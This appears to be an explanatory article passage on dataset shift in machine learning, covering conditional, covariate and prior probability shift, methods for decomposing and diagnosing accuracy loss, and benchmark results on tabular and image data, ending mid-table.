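If a model's inputs x leave out a variable c that affects y, P(y|x) changes when P(c|x) does, even if P(y|x, c) is the same everywhere. Suppose a model predicts employment from age and sex. Among people of one age and sex, 80% of graduates and 40% of others have jobs, in every state. In a state where 20% of this group are graduates, 48% of the group have jobs, so the best guess for each of them is "not employed", which is right 52% of the time. In a state where half are graduates, 60% have jobs, and the same guess is right 40% of the time. Education has the same effect in both states, but because the model leaves it out, the difference in the share of graduates becomes a conditional shift.

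If the model could use education, it would predict jobs only for graduates, with accuracies of 64% and 70% in the two places. Adding education turns the conditional shift into a covariate shift, because the full set of inputs now has the same relationship to the label in both places. Whether a change counts as conditional shift therefore depends on which inputs the modeller chooses.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy into three terms

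With some labels from deployment, a modeller can estimate how much of a loss in accuracy comes from conditional shift. The standard method divides the loss by changing P(x) first and P(y|x) second. This requires knowing the classifier's error on deployment inputs under the old labelling rule, but the training data contain no evidence of that error for inputs that never occur in training.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by comparing the two labelling rules only on inputs that are common in both places. They define a shared input distribution with density

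s(x) ∝ p_A(x) p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)),

which is high where both densities are high and close to zero where either is. Let e_A(x) and e_B(x) be the same classifier's chance of error at x under the old and new labelling rules, and let E_A, E_S and E_B be averages over the training, shared and deployment inputs. Then

R_B(f) − R_A(f) = (E_S[e_A] − E_A[e_A]) + E_S[e_B − e_A] + (E_B[e_B] − E_S[e_B]).

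This is a telescoping sum: the middle quantities cancel and leave the total change. Each term suggests a different response.

- The common-input term, E_S[e_A] − E_A[e_A], is large when the inputs found in both places are harder than the average training input. Giving those inputs more weight in training may help.
- The conditional term, E_S[e_B − e_A], is large when the same inputs have become harder for the classifier because their labels have changed. The modeller may need new labels or new features.
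- The new-input term, E_B[e_B] − E_S[e_B], is large when the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The modeller should collect labels for those.

For hospitals A and C, the shared distribution has 72% clear, 14% hazy and 14% dense images. The average errors of A's classifier are:

| Images from | Labels from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Hospital A | 13.0% |
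| Shared distribution | Hospital A | 10.6% |
| Shared distribution | Hospital C | 16.2% |
| Hospital C | Hospital C | 13.0% |

The three terms are −2.4, +5.6 and −3.2 points. They add up to zero because accuracy is 87% at both hospitals, but the conditional term shows the harm that an easier mix of images had offset. Under the standard division, this harm was four points. The figures differ because 14% of the shared images are hazy, compared with 10% of hospital C's. The size of the conditional term depends on which shared distribution is chosen, although Cai and colleagues found that other reasonable choices led to similar conclusions.

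In practice, nobody has a sample from the shared distribution, so Cai and colleagues reweight the samples they do have:

1. Mix inputs from training and deployment in equal proportions and train a domain classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that x came from deployment.
2. Average the classifier's losses on labelled training cases, weighting each by π(x). This estimates E_S[e_A].
3. Average its losses on labelled deployment cases, weighting each by 1 − π(x). This estimates E_S[e_B].
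4. Take the ordinary average loss in training and in deployment, and subtract to get the three terms.

The weights are correct because π(x) = p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)), which is proportional to s(x) / p_A(x). They lie between 0 and 1, whereas the importance weights used to correct covariate shift have no upper limit. A simple formula adjusts for samples of different sizes.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, using random forests that predicted whether a person had a job. They built each shift, so they knew the correct answer. The table gives the estimated terms in percentage points, with standard errors of up to about one point.

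| Shift | Common-input term | Conditional term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or under to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method correctly attributed the loss of accuracy to conditional shift in the Maryland case and to a change of inputs in the other two. Accuracy had fallen from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When the team restored education as an input and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

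The method was less useful for choosing between the remedies for a change of inputs. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the new-input term was the largest, which would suggest collecting more data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

The method doesn't apply if the two places have no inputs in common, because there is then no shared distribution. The conditional term is also an average, so it can be close to zero when labels have become easier to predict for some people and harder for others.

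### How often conditional shift dominates

Most benchmarks of distribution shift had used images and text. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that tabular data had received little attention, although lenders and hospitals rely on it. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, applied the three-term decomposition to tabular data. Its tasks included predicting a person's income from census records and predicting whether a taxi ride would last more than half an hour.

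The team has since expanded the study and renamed it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025). It now covers 8 data sets, 172 pairs of training and deployment distributions, and 90,000 configurations of 45 methods. The team finds that conditional shift is the most common kind in their collection, and that methods designed to be robust to shift do no better than ordinary ones.

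The 2023 conference version, which covers 5 data sets, 22 methods and 86,000 configurations, also gives percentages, but they are inconsistent. In the introduction, Liu and colleagues write that conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of the pairs that lost more than eight points of accuracy. In the results, they write that it accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of these pairs and over 60% in 70.2%.

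They count 169 such pairs, but 169 is also the total number of natural pairs in the settings they selected, and one of those pairs, New York in 2010 and in 2017, lost only 6.4 points. Also, no whole number out of 169 rounds to 87.2% or 70.2%, whereas 41 and 33 out of 47 do. The number of pairs with large losses may therefore be much smaller than 169. Conditional shift dominates on either figure, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

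The mix varies considerably across the seven examples that Liu and colleagues describe in detail. Each uses XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Task | Training | Deployment | Points of accuracy lost | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income over $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
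| Recent change of address | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income over $50,000 | Mostly younger Californians | Mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling because they found few natural shifts in which the inputs were the main cause, and those few were changes over time. Almost all their pairs compare places, so the results are better evidence about moving a model to another state than about continuing to use it in the same one. Where conditional shift dominated, a model's accuracy in training also predicted its accuracy in deployment less well.

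Some older benchmarks hardly test for conditional shift at all. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five popular tables, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. They then compared the old model's error with that of a model fitted to the new group:

relative regret = R_B(old model) / R_B(best model for B) − 1.

Relative regret was small in all five tables, so a method could do well on them even if it couldn't handle a change in the labelling rule.

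Liu and colleagues suggest that conditional shift is more common in tables than in images because tables omit more of the information that determines the label. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of that information, but a census record contains only part of what determines a person's income. This is a conjecture, though the team tested it in one case by looking for the missing information.

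### From California to Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues trained the income classifier on 20,000 Californians, using nine features such as age, education, occupation and working hours. It was 10.3 points less accurate on people in Puerto Rico. (The accuracies marked on their chart, 81.4% and 71.8%, differ by 9.6 points.) They attributed 89% of the loss to conditional shift, meaning that people with similar records had different chances of a high income in the two places.

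To find out which people were affected, they fitted one income model to California and another to Puerto Rico, weighting both samples towards the shared distribution. They then trained a shallow decision tree to predict how much the two models' predictions differed for a given person. The tree's branches give simple rules that describe the affected group. The predictions differed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education.

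These jobs depend heavily on communication, which suggested that the missing variable was language. Most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, although English is also an official language. The original table had no language feature, so the team added one for English proficiency, labelled ENG, from the Census Bureau's survey. They retrained on Californians only, and the loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. All 22 methods improved there.

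Adding the feature barely changed accuracy in California, from 81.4% to 81.5% on the chart, but raised it by about eight points in Puerto Rico. This can happen when a variable affects relatively few people in training and many in deployment. A developer who had tested the feature only on Californians would have had no reason to keep it.

English proficiency varies greatly between the two places, so ENG may partly stand in for other differences, such as wages or the cost of living, and the result does not prove that language causes the difference in incomes. Liu and colleagues say only that the absence of ENG may be one cause of the shift. They also tried the feature in South Dakota, where it brought no significant improvement. A feature helps only if it captures what differs between two places, so one that helps with one pair of places may be useless for another.

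### New labels, new features and recent data

When nobody can identify the missing variable, the modeller needs labels from deployment. A few can be enough if they come from the right cases. Hospital C needs to learn only that haze now usually means pneumonia, which is true of 80% of its hazy images. If it labelled 21 hazy images, the majority would show pneumonia 99.9% of the time. Since only one image in ten is hazy, it would need a random sample of about 210 patients to get as many.

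Liu and colleagues found the same advantage in Puerto Rico. For each of five standard methods, they added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico, chosen either at random or from the group the decision tree had identified, and the targeted examples improved accuracy more. However, identifying the group had required labelled data from Puerto Rico, and the team warns that targeted collection can raise privacy concerns for marginalised groups.

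Labels from deployment can also help choose a model. When Liu and colleagues picked each method's settings by accuracy on Puerto Rican data instead of Californian data, the tree-based methods and the methods designed for robustness improved substantially. They conclude that even a small labelled sample from deployment is useful for this.

If P(y|x) keeps changing, a modeller can retrain at intervals on only the most recent cases. The length of this window involves a trade-off, because a long window includes outdated labels and a short one gives noisy estimates. Suppose P(pneumonia | hazy) rises by δ with each hazy patient. The average case in a window of n is about n/2 patients old, so the estimate lags by nδ/2. If v is the variance of a single label, the expected squared error is about

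n²δ²/4 + v/n,

which is smallest when n = (2v/δ²)^(1/3). With v = 0.25 and a rise of 10 percentage points per 1,000 hazy patients, the best window is about 370 patients. If the rise is ten times slower, it is about 1,700. After a sudden change, the best window begins at the change. Klinkenberg's work on drifting concepts, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues list among the remedies, compares dropping old examples with merely giving them less weight.

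Retraining cannot keep up if labels arrive late. If doctors confirm each diagnosis only after another 1,000 hazy patients have arrived, the estimate lags by a further 10 points, however well the modeller chooses the window. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer whose model predicted which customers would leave. After a marketing campaign, the model did much worse on new customers, but the company found out only months later, when it could see who had left.

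The window length is best chosen by testing on cases that come after the training cases, as they will in use. A random split mixes old and new cases in both parts, which hides the harm from outdated labels. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses earlier work that recommends splitting tables by time, especially in industry, where records usually have timestamps. It also develops a training procedure for such data.

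### Finding who is affected

Retraining the whole model to fix a problem that affects some people can make its predictions worse for the rest. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, looks for the affected subgroup and then for the variables responsible. The user first sets the minimum subgroup size, as a share of all cases, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, τ.

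For conditional shift, the first stage tests the hypothesis that no subgroup of that size has lost more than τ because P(y|x) changed. The method splits the data in two, estimates e_A(x) and e_B(x) on one part, and puts a case in the suspect group if e_B(x) − e_A(x) exceeds τ. It then tests on the other part whether the suspect group has lost more than τ. Using the same data for both steps would exaggerate the loss, because some cases would be in the group only by chance. A similar test looks for subgroups harmed by a change in P(x).

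If the first stage finds a subgroup, the second stage tests each variable or group of variables to see whether a shift involving it alone could explain the losses. Variables that pass are candidates for an expert to check. Passing is not proof, because a variable can also pass when there is too little data to rule it out.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each distribution, SHIFT detected a conditional shift confined to one subgroup 56% of the time. Two standard tests for differences between distributions detected it 26% and 6% of the time.

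The method's developers also studied the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, using a neural network that predicted public health insurance. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up half of Louisiana's cases. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a possible explanation. The developers compared retraining the model for everyone with a targeted update that used only the demographic variables and changed predictions only in the affected subgroup. The table gives the AUC, multiplied by 100.

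| Model | Everyone | Subgroup harmed by the shift | Subgroup harmed by general retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Targeted update | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

Both updates helped the people harmed by the shift almost equally. The targeted update's main advantage was that it avoided harming another subgroup, for whom general retraining made predictions worse than guessing. However, the developers picked that subgroup because general retraining did poorly there, which biases the comparison in favour of the targeted update. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 25 to 59 for general retraining and 47 to 84 for the targeted update.

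Different diagnostic methods can identify different variables. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, reports that between Nebraska and Louisiana the link between income and insurance changed most. Namkoong measured how much the link changed, whereas SHIFT searches for changes that explain lost accuracy, and a large change in one variable may not reduce accuracy much. Feng and colleagues make the same distinction. Accuracy losses vary from one kind of patient to another, and they score each variable by the share of this variation that a shift involving it could explain.

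In another test of SHIFT, a readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy when it moved from a university hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency-department visits as the leading explanation for both the covariate shift and the conditional shift. That pattern can mean that a variable's definition has changed, and the developers found that the two hospitals had extracted the number from their records differently. Retraining would have fitted the model to this data-processing error. After the developers corrected the extraction, SHIFT no longer found a significant subgroup loss from covariate shift.

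## Where the categories overlap and what data cannot decide

The 2012 definitions put every dataset shift in exactly one category, but only after someone has chosen the inputs and decided whether they cause the label. People can disagree about both choices, and a different choice can put the same shift in a different category.

### One change that fits two definitions

Many later papers drop the causal condition. They define covariate shift by a fixed P(y|x) and prior probability shift by a fixed P(x|y). González and colleagues show that a single change can then meet both definitions. Suppose positive cases are spread evenly between a and b and negative cases evenly between c and d, with a < b < c < d. If positive cases become more common, P(x|y) stays the same because each class is still spread evenly over its own interval. P(y|x) also stays the same because an input in the first interval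 is always positive and an input in the second is always negative.

González and colleagues remove the overlap by requiring that covariate shift also change P(x|y), so the example counts only as prior probability shift. But they also write that prior probability shift changes P(y|x), which, taken literally, excludes the example from that category too.

The overlap does little harm in practice. With two classes, it arises only when no input occurs in both classes, and the two corrections then give the same result. Each input's importance weight equals the ratio of new to old frequency for its class, and rescaling scores of 0 and 1 does not change them.

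Looser definitions overlap far more. In *SHIFT15M*, a collection of fashion data, Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021) define concept drift as any change in P(y|x) or P(x|y), whether or not P(x) or P(y) changes. Under this definition, the difference between hospitals A and B is both covariate shift and concept drift. Concept drift also includes every other dataset shift except those that leave both conditional distributions unchanged, as with the two intervals.

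### Blurred photographs

Suppose an animal shelter's camera photographs equal numbers of cats and dogs. A sharp picture always shows which animal it is, and a blurred one gives no clue. At first, 10% of the pictures of each animal are blurred. Then someone scratches the lens, and that share rises to 50%.

Suppose a classifier has to identify cats in pictures of animals, half of which are cats. Sharp pictures can always be classified correctly, but a blurred picture has a 50% chance of showing a cat. If the share of blurred pictures rises from 10% to 50% among cats and other animals alike, the best classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, although P(y|x) has not changed. This is covariate shift if the inputs cause the labels, and concept shift if the labels cause the inputs. It counts as concept shift in the second case because P(y) is the same but P(blurred | cat) has risen. The best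 classifier and its accuracy are the same in both cases.

González and colleagues class a damaged sensor or a change in lighting as covariate shift. That is correct only if P(y|x) stays the same. If a scratch on the sensor made floppy ears look pointed, a picture with pointed ears would be less likely to show a cat than before. Both P(x) and P(y|x) would then change, and in an X→Y problem the shift would belong among the "other shifts".

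The direction of causation between an image and its label depends on what the label records. If it records the animal's species, this suggests Y→X, because the animal was a cat before anyone photographed it. But the label in an image collection is often what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, which suggests X→Y. If a blurred dog looks like a cat to both the annotator and the classifier, the classifier predicts the annotation correctly but gets the species wrong. The same ambiguity arises in a hospital, where the label "pneumonia" may come from a radiologist who has read the X-ray or from a laboratory test. The modeller has to decide which label matters before determining the direction of causation.

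### Dropping a feature

The category of a shift also depends on how much detail the inputs contain. Tasche (2022) showed in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* that dropping a feature or making it coarser can remove covariate shift but never prior probability shift.

Suppose hospitals A and B record only whether an X-ray is dense, so that clear and hazy images fall into one group.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
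|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are dense | 20% | 20% |
| Pneumonia rate, dense images | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia rate, other images | 14% | 27% |

If we divide the images into three kinds and treat the inputs as causes, the difference between the hospitals is covariate shift. If we divide the same patients' images into only two kinds, P(x) is the same at both hospitals but P(y|x) differs, which is concept shift.

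The dropped detail acts like the missing education variable in the employment example: among the images that are not dense, 25% are hazy in hospital A and 62.5% in hospital B. Prior probability shift avoids this problem. If t is the part of the input that the modeller keeps and r the part that the modeller drops, then

P(t|y) = Σ_r P(t, r|y),

and every term in the sum stays fixed. During hospital A's epidemic, 62% of pneumonia patients have dense images, as before, whether or not anyone separates the clear images from the hazy ones.

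Tasche also proved that when x is reduced to t, covariate shift still holds under every possible change in the mix of training inputs if and only if P(y|t) = P(y|x) in training. This means that the dropped part of x adds nothing to the prediction. Statisticians call such a t "sufficient". For a particular change, covariate shift may still hold by chance even if t is not sufficient.

The exact score P(y|x) is sufficient, but the label from thresholding it usually isn't. In Tasche's example, 30% of training cases belong to class 1, and the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 1.5. The deployment inputs follow a single Gaussian with mean 2.5 and the same overall variance as the training inputs. Under covariate shift, averaging the exact scores gives the true frequency of class 1, 76%. Using only the best classifier's labels, and assuming each label is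 right as often as in training, gives 63%.

### One set of inputs, two explanations

Suppose hospital A has collected the X-rays from its epidemic but has no diagnoses yet. The table shows two accounts of the same 1,000 patients.

| Images | Patients | With pneumonia, if covariate shift | With pneumonia, if prior probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 397 | 20 | 60 |
| Hazy | 231 | 92 | 160 |
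| Dense | 372 | 335 | 360 |
| All | 1,000 | 447 | 580 |

In the covariate-shift column, each kind of image has the same pneumonia rate as before. In the prior-shift column, sick and healthy patients look as they did before, and a pneumonia rate of 58% reproduces the mix of images exactly. Under covariate shift, the hospital's old rule is 85.1% accurate, and calling hazy images pneumonia would lower accuracy to 80.4%. Under prior probability shift, the same change would raise accuracy from 76.8% to 85.7%.

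Collecting more X-rays would not help, because the distribution of X-rays is the same under both accounts. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) states more generally that if two joint shifts produce the same input distribution, they cannot be distinguished even with unlimited labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. In the extreme case where inputs and labels are independent, the class frequencies can change without affecting the inputs.

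Unlabelled inputs can still rule out some explanations. At hospital A, 28% of pneumonia patients and 17% of other patients have hazy images. Pure prior probability shift would change only the proportions of these two groups, so it could not produce the 50% of hazy images at hospital B. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because, as long as every kind of input occurred in training, some set of importance weights will reproduce any new mix of inputs.

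The choice therefore requires an assumption from outside the data. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, notes that the two assumptions tend to give clearly different estimates, and follows Storkey in choosing between them by causal direction. An epidemic is a good reason to favour prior probability shift. But the causal direction can be unclear, as with the shelter's photographs, and even knowing it does not guarantee that only the cause has changed.

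### Later categories for mixed shifts

Since 2012, researchers have named several kinds of shift in which both the inputs and the labels change but some structure remains.

| Category | What the assumption keeps fixed | Do unlabelled inputs determine the class frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Factorizable joint shift | The odds between classes at each input, up to one constant per pair of classes | No, without a further condition |
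| Sparse joint shift | P(x \| y, t), where t is a few features | Usually, if t is known |
| Generalised label shift | P(T(x) \| y), for some transformation T | Yes, if T is known and separates the classes |
| Subpopulation shift | P(x \| subgroup) | Yes, if the subgroups are known and distinguishable |

*Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) assumes that the ratio of deployment to training probability is a product of one function of the input and one function of the label:

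P_B(x, y) / P_A(x, y) = u(x) v(y).

Setting v(y) = 1 gives covariate shift, and setting u(x) = 1 gives prior probability shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, explains that any factorizable joint shift amounts to a prior probability shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an epidemic might change the share of sick patients, and a new referral rule might then change which images reach the hospital.

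Under this assumption, with two classes, the shift multiplies the odds of pneumonia at every input by the same constant c = v(1)/v(0). For any c, some u(x) makes the mix of images match the observed mix. The table applies four values of c to the epidemic X-rays.

| c | Clear | Hazy | Dense | Overall pneumonia rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 6% | 47% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 90% | 45% |
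| 3.4 | 15% | 69% | 97% | 58% |
| 10 | 34% | 87% | 99% | 71% |

The rows for 1 and 3.4 are the earlier covariate-shift and prior-shift accounts, and every value between them fits equally well. Tasche proved that, with two classes and no input that determines the label, every class frequency between 0 and 1 is compatible with the same inputs. According to the 2022 proposal, unlabelled data do not contain enough information to identify the factorisation. The proposal's estimation method tends to return plain covariate shift unless the user first divides the inputs into discrete groups.

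Still, the hospital is missing only one number, c. The order of patients by risk is the same in every row, so the hospital knows who is most likely to be ill but not how many are. If it learned the overall pneumonia rate from other records, it could calculate c.

Another assumption can also supply c. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes that the input distribution of every class is multiplied by the same function h(x), and that each product is still a probability distribution. If every class still occurs, and no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others, the unlabelled inputs determine a single answer. Tasche shows that the EM procedure can lead to such a solution, which sets the class frequencies as under prior probability shift and attributes any remaining mismatch in the inputs to covariate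 shift.

A single answer may still be wrong. For hospital B, this solution matches the mix of images perfectly but gives the same estimate as EM did earlier, 59%, far above the true 39.5%. The assumption excludes any pure covariate shift that changes the class frequencies, which is the kind of shift that occurs at hospital B.

Sparse joint shift, which covers the earlier case of a disease test whose recall depends on age, is easier to determine from unlabeled data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduced it along with SEES, a method that estimates the change in a model's performance without deployment labels and identifies the shifted features. The shift can be determined because it is an ordinary prior probability shift among patients of the same age. Tasche concludes that the inputs should determine the shift most of the time,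 since it is usually enough for a classifier to tell the classes apart within each group.

The shift has to be sparse because the assumption would allow any shift at all if all the features could change together with the label. Tasche also warns that the two brute-force searches proposed for finding the shifted features have problems that may make their use questionable.

Grouping by a feature can also test for prior probability shift. Under this kind of shift, the estimate from all patients together should match the combined estimate from separate groups, whatever the grouping. In the earlier example, the two estimates were 46% and 50%. With large samples, a difference of that size would show that P(x|y) had changed.

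*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a similar example with age, disease and symptoms. The joint change in age and disease has two parts, a new mix of ages and a new disease rate at each age. Its model focuses on the disease rates and assumes that people of the same age and disease status have the same symptoms as before.

Generalised label shift assumes that some transformation T(x) has the same distribution within each class before and after the shift. If new photographs show cats and dogs against different backgrounds, T might be the shape of the animal. This assumption alone excludes nothing, since a T that gives every input the same value satisfies it. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* uses a stricter version, in which T must also retain all the information in the inputs about the label. Tasche proves that the usual score correction for prior probability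 shift then applies. But someone has to find T, and they cannot use unlabelled photographs to confirm that its distribution within each class has stayed the same.

In subpopulation shift, the subgroups within a class become more or less common, but each subgroup looks the same as before. Fawcett and Flach's phone fraudsters are an example. If the training data identify the type of fraudster, the modeller can treat each type as its own class and use the methods for prior probability shift. González and colleagues classify a similar case, in which one cluster of positive examples grows, as "local covariate shift". P(y|x) stays fixed only if that cluster does not overlap with the negative examples, because an input in the overlap becomes more likely to be positive as the cluster grows.

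### The 2012 verdict on mixed shifts

Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered mixed shifts both rarer than the other kinds and impossible to solve. The claim that they are rarer has held up poorly, since conditional shift dominates in the tabular comparisons of Liu and colleagues, and real changes seldom leave P(x) exactly as it was. The causal conditions also make the category larger than necessary. Under these conditions, the difference between hospitals A and B counts as one of the "other shifts", although hospital B can use A's scores without correction.

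The claim of impossibility is true if the shift is unrestricted and nobody has labels from deployment. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this for prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to include the true one with a stated probability. The proof compares two deployment distributions with the same inputs but different labels. A rule that uses no deployment labels behaves identically under both, so it cannot adapt to whichever is true. The proof does not rule out adaptation under covariate shift, prior probability shift or any other assumption that limits the possible deployment distributions. Sparse joint shift is such an assumption, and it makes some of the supposedly impossible cases solvable.

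In the 2012 example where a threshold becomes a band, neither P(x) nor P(y) changes. Tasche shows that, with two classes, factorizable joint shift cannot represent such a change, because the only solution that fits both unchanged distributions is no shift at all.

The simple taxonomy has a good defence if its categories are treated as assumptions. Tasche points out that covariate shift and prior probability shift are constructive. Each keeps part of the training distribution fixed, and that part and the new input or class frequencies together specify the deployment distribution. If P(y|x) is fixed, a hospital can keep its scores and, if its model fits badly, reweight the training data. If P(x|y) is fixed, it can estimate the new class frequencies and rescale the scores. "Concept shift" and "other shifts" don't specify what stays fixed, so they don't lead to any particular correction.

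A hospital that cannot choose between the two assumptions can work out the consequences of both. In the epidemic example, clear X-rays are classified as "no pneumonia" and dense ones as "pneumonia" under either assumption. Only the classification of hazy X-rays, 231 in every 1,000, depends on which assumption is used. Their pneumonia rate is 40% under one and 69% under the other, so diagnosing 30 randomly chosen hazy cases would show which of the two assumptions is correct about 95% of the time.

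## How much accuracy is lost on real data

Most measurements of lost accuracy come from benchmarks that pair a training set with test data from a different source. Benchmark designers rarely say which category a shift belongs to, because that requires assuming what stayed the same between the training and test data.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested whether the resulting accuracies would hold on new images. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, kept to a similar upload period, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images this way, and also a new CIFAR-10 test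 set of 2,000 images.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set and by 3 to 15 points on their new CIFAR-10 one. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test set came with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If researchers had only fitted their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images, though they could not rule out that fitting to the old test set had inflated every model's accuracy by the same amount.

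Recht and colleagues built three versions of the ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidate images. Each crowd worker looked at a grid of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. How hard the images were depended on their selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked an image.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
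|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The shift in the last row raised accuracy. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs, so the 14-point swing in accuracy came only from how clearly the photographs show their subjects. The classes are equally common in the old and new sets. As with the blurred photographs of cats and dogs, the change is covariate shift if the picture determines the label and concept shift if the object determines the picture.

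Recht and colleagues matched the original selection frequencies to make the new images as easy as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* why this did not work. Each measured frequency was noisy because it came from only about ten workers per image. Suppose that workers pick a clear picture 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time, and that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are clear but only 20% of the Flickr candidates are. Among pictures that exactly eight of ten workers picked, about 87% of ImageNet's are then clear, but only about 29% of the candidates are. Matching on measured frequency therefore yields new pictures that are harder than the originals.

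Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the first measurements had been slightly higher for the new images. Reweighting the new images to match the original frequencies reduced the average accuracy loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and using a statistical model of the true frequencies to correct for this reduced the loss to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

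About eight of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy came from selection bias. The models did misclassify those images, and the bias was itself a dataset shift, though the builders introduced it by accident. The remaining 3.6 points could reflect other differences between the image sets or some adaptive overfitting.

Researchers now treat the new set, ImageNet-V2, as fairly ordinary data. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it as an in-distribution reference alongside the original test images. Its out-of-distribution tests use sketches, sculptures, unusual viewpoints, and photographs on which standard models fail.

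### Corrupted photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C in 2019 by adding noise, blur and similar effects to existing test images. Each altered image keeps its label, so the class frequencies stay the same and only the appearance of each class changes. The drop in accuracy depends on how strong they chose to make these effects, so one can infer little from it about how often a deployed model would encounter such images.

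Large pretrained models still lose accuracy on damaged images. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can classify photographs without further training. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, reduced its ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Frost reduced the accuracy of DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, by 3.3% on food photographs.

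### New cameras, hospitals and schools

WILDS is a collection of ten real-world data sets with natural shifts, meaning that nobody edited the inputs to create them. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that even methods that do very well on synthetic shifts still lose a lot of accuracy on natural ones.

In Camelyon17, one of its data sets, the task is to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a standard image network trained on patches from three hospitals was 96.6% accurate on new patches from those hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at two others. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and scan their slides. If so, healthy and cancerous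 tissue both look different at a new hospital, which changes P(x|y).

Two other WILDS data sets remain difficult in 2026. In iWildCam, a model has to name the animal in photos taken by automatic cameras it was not trained on. The usual score is macro-F1, which penalises both missed animals and false identifications. It gives rare species the same weight as common ones. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026) reports 39.2 out of 100 for its CLIP-based method, compared with 35.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. In FMoW, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classifies images from 2016 to 2018. The same method reaches 59.0% overall but 46.5% in the region where it does worst. These scores measure performance after the shift, so they can't be used alone to work out how much accuracy was lost.

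For tabular data, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports how much accuracy carefully tuned tree-based models lose on 15 tasks. Six of these tasks show the range of losses.

| Prediction | What differs in deployment | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 points |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 points |
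| Public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 points |
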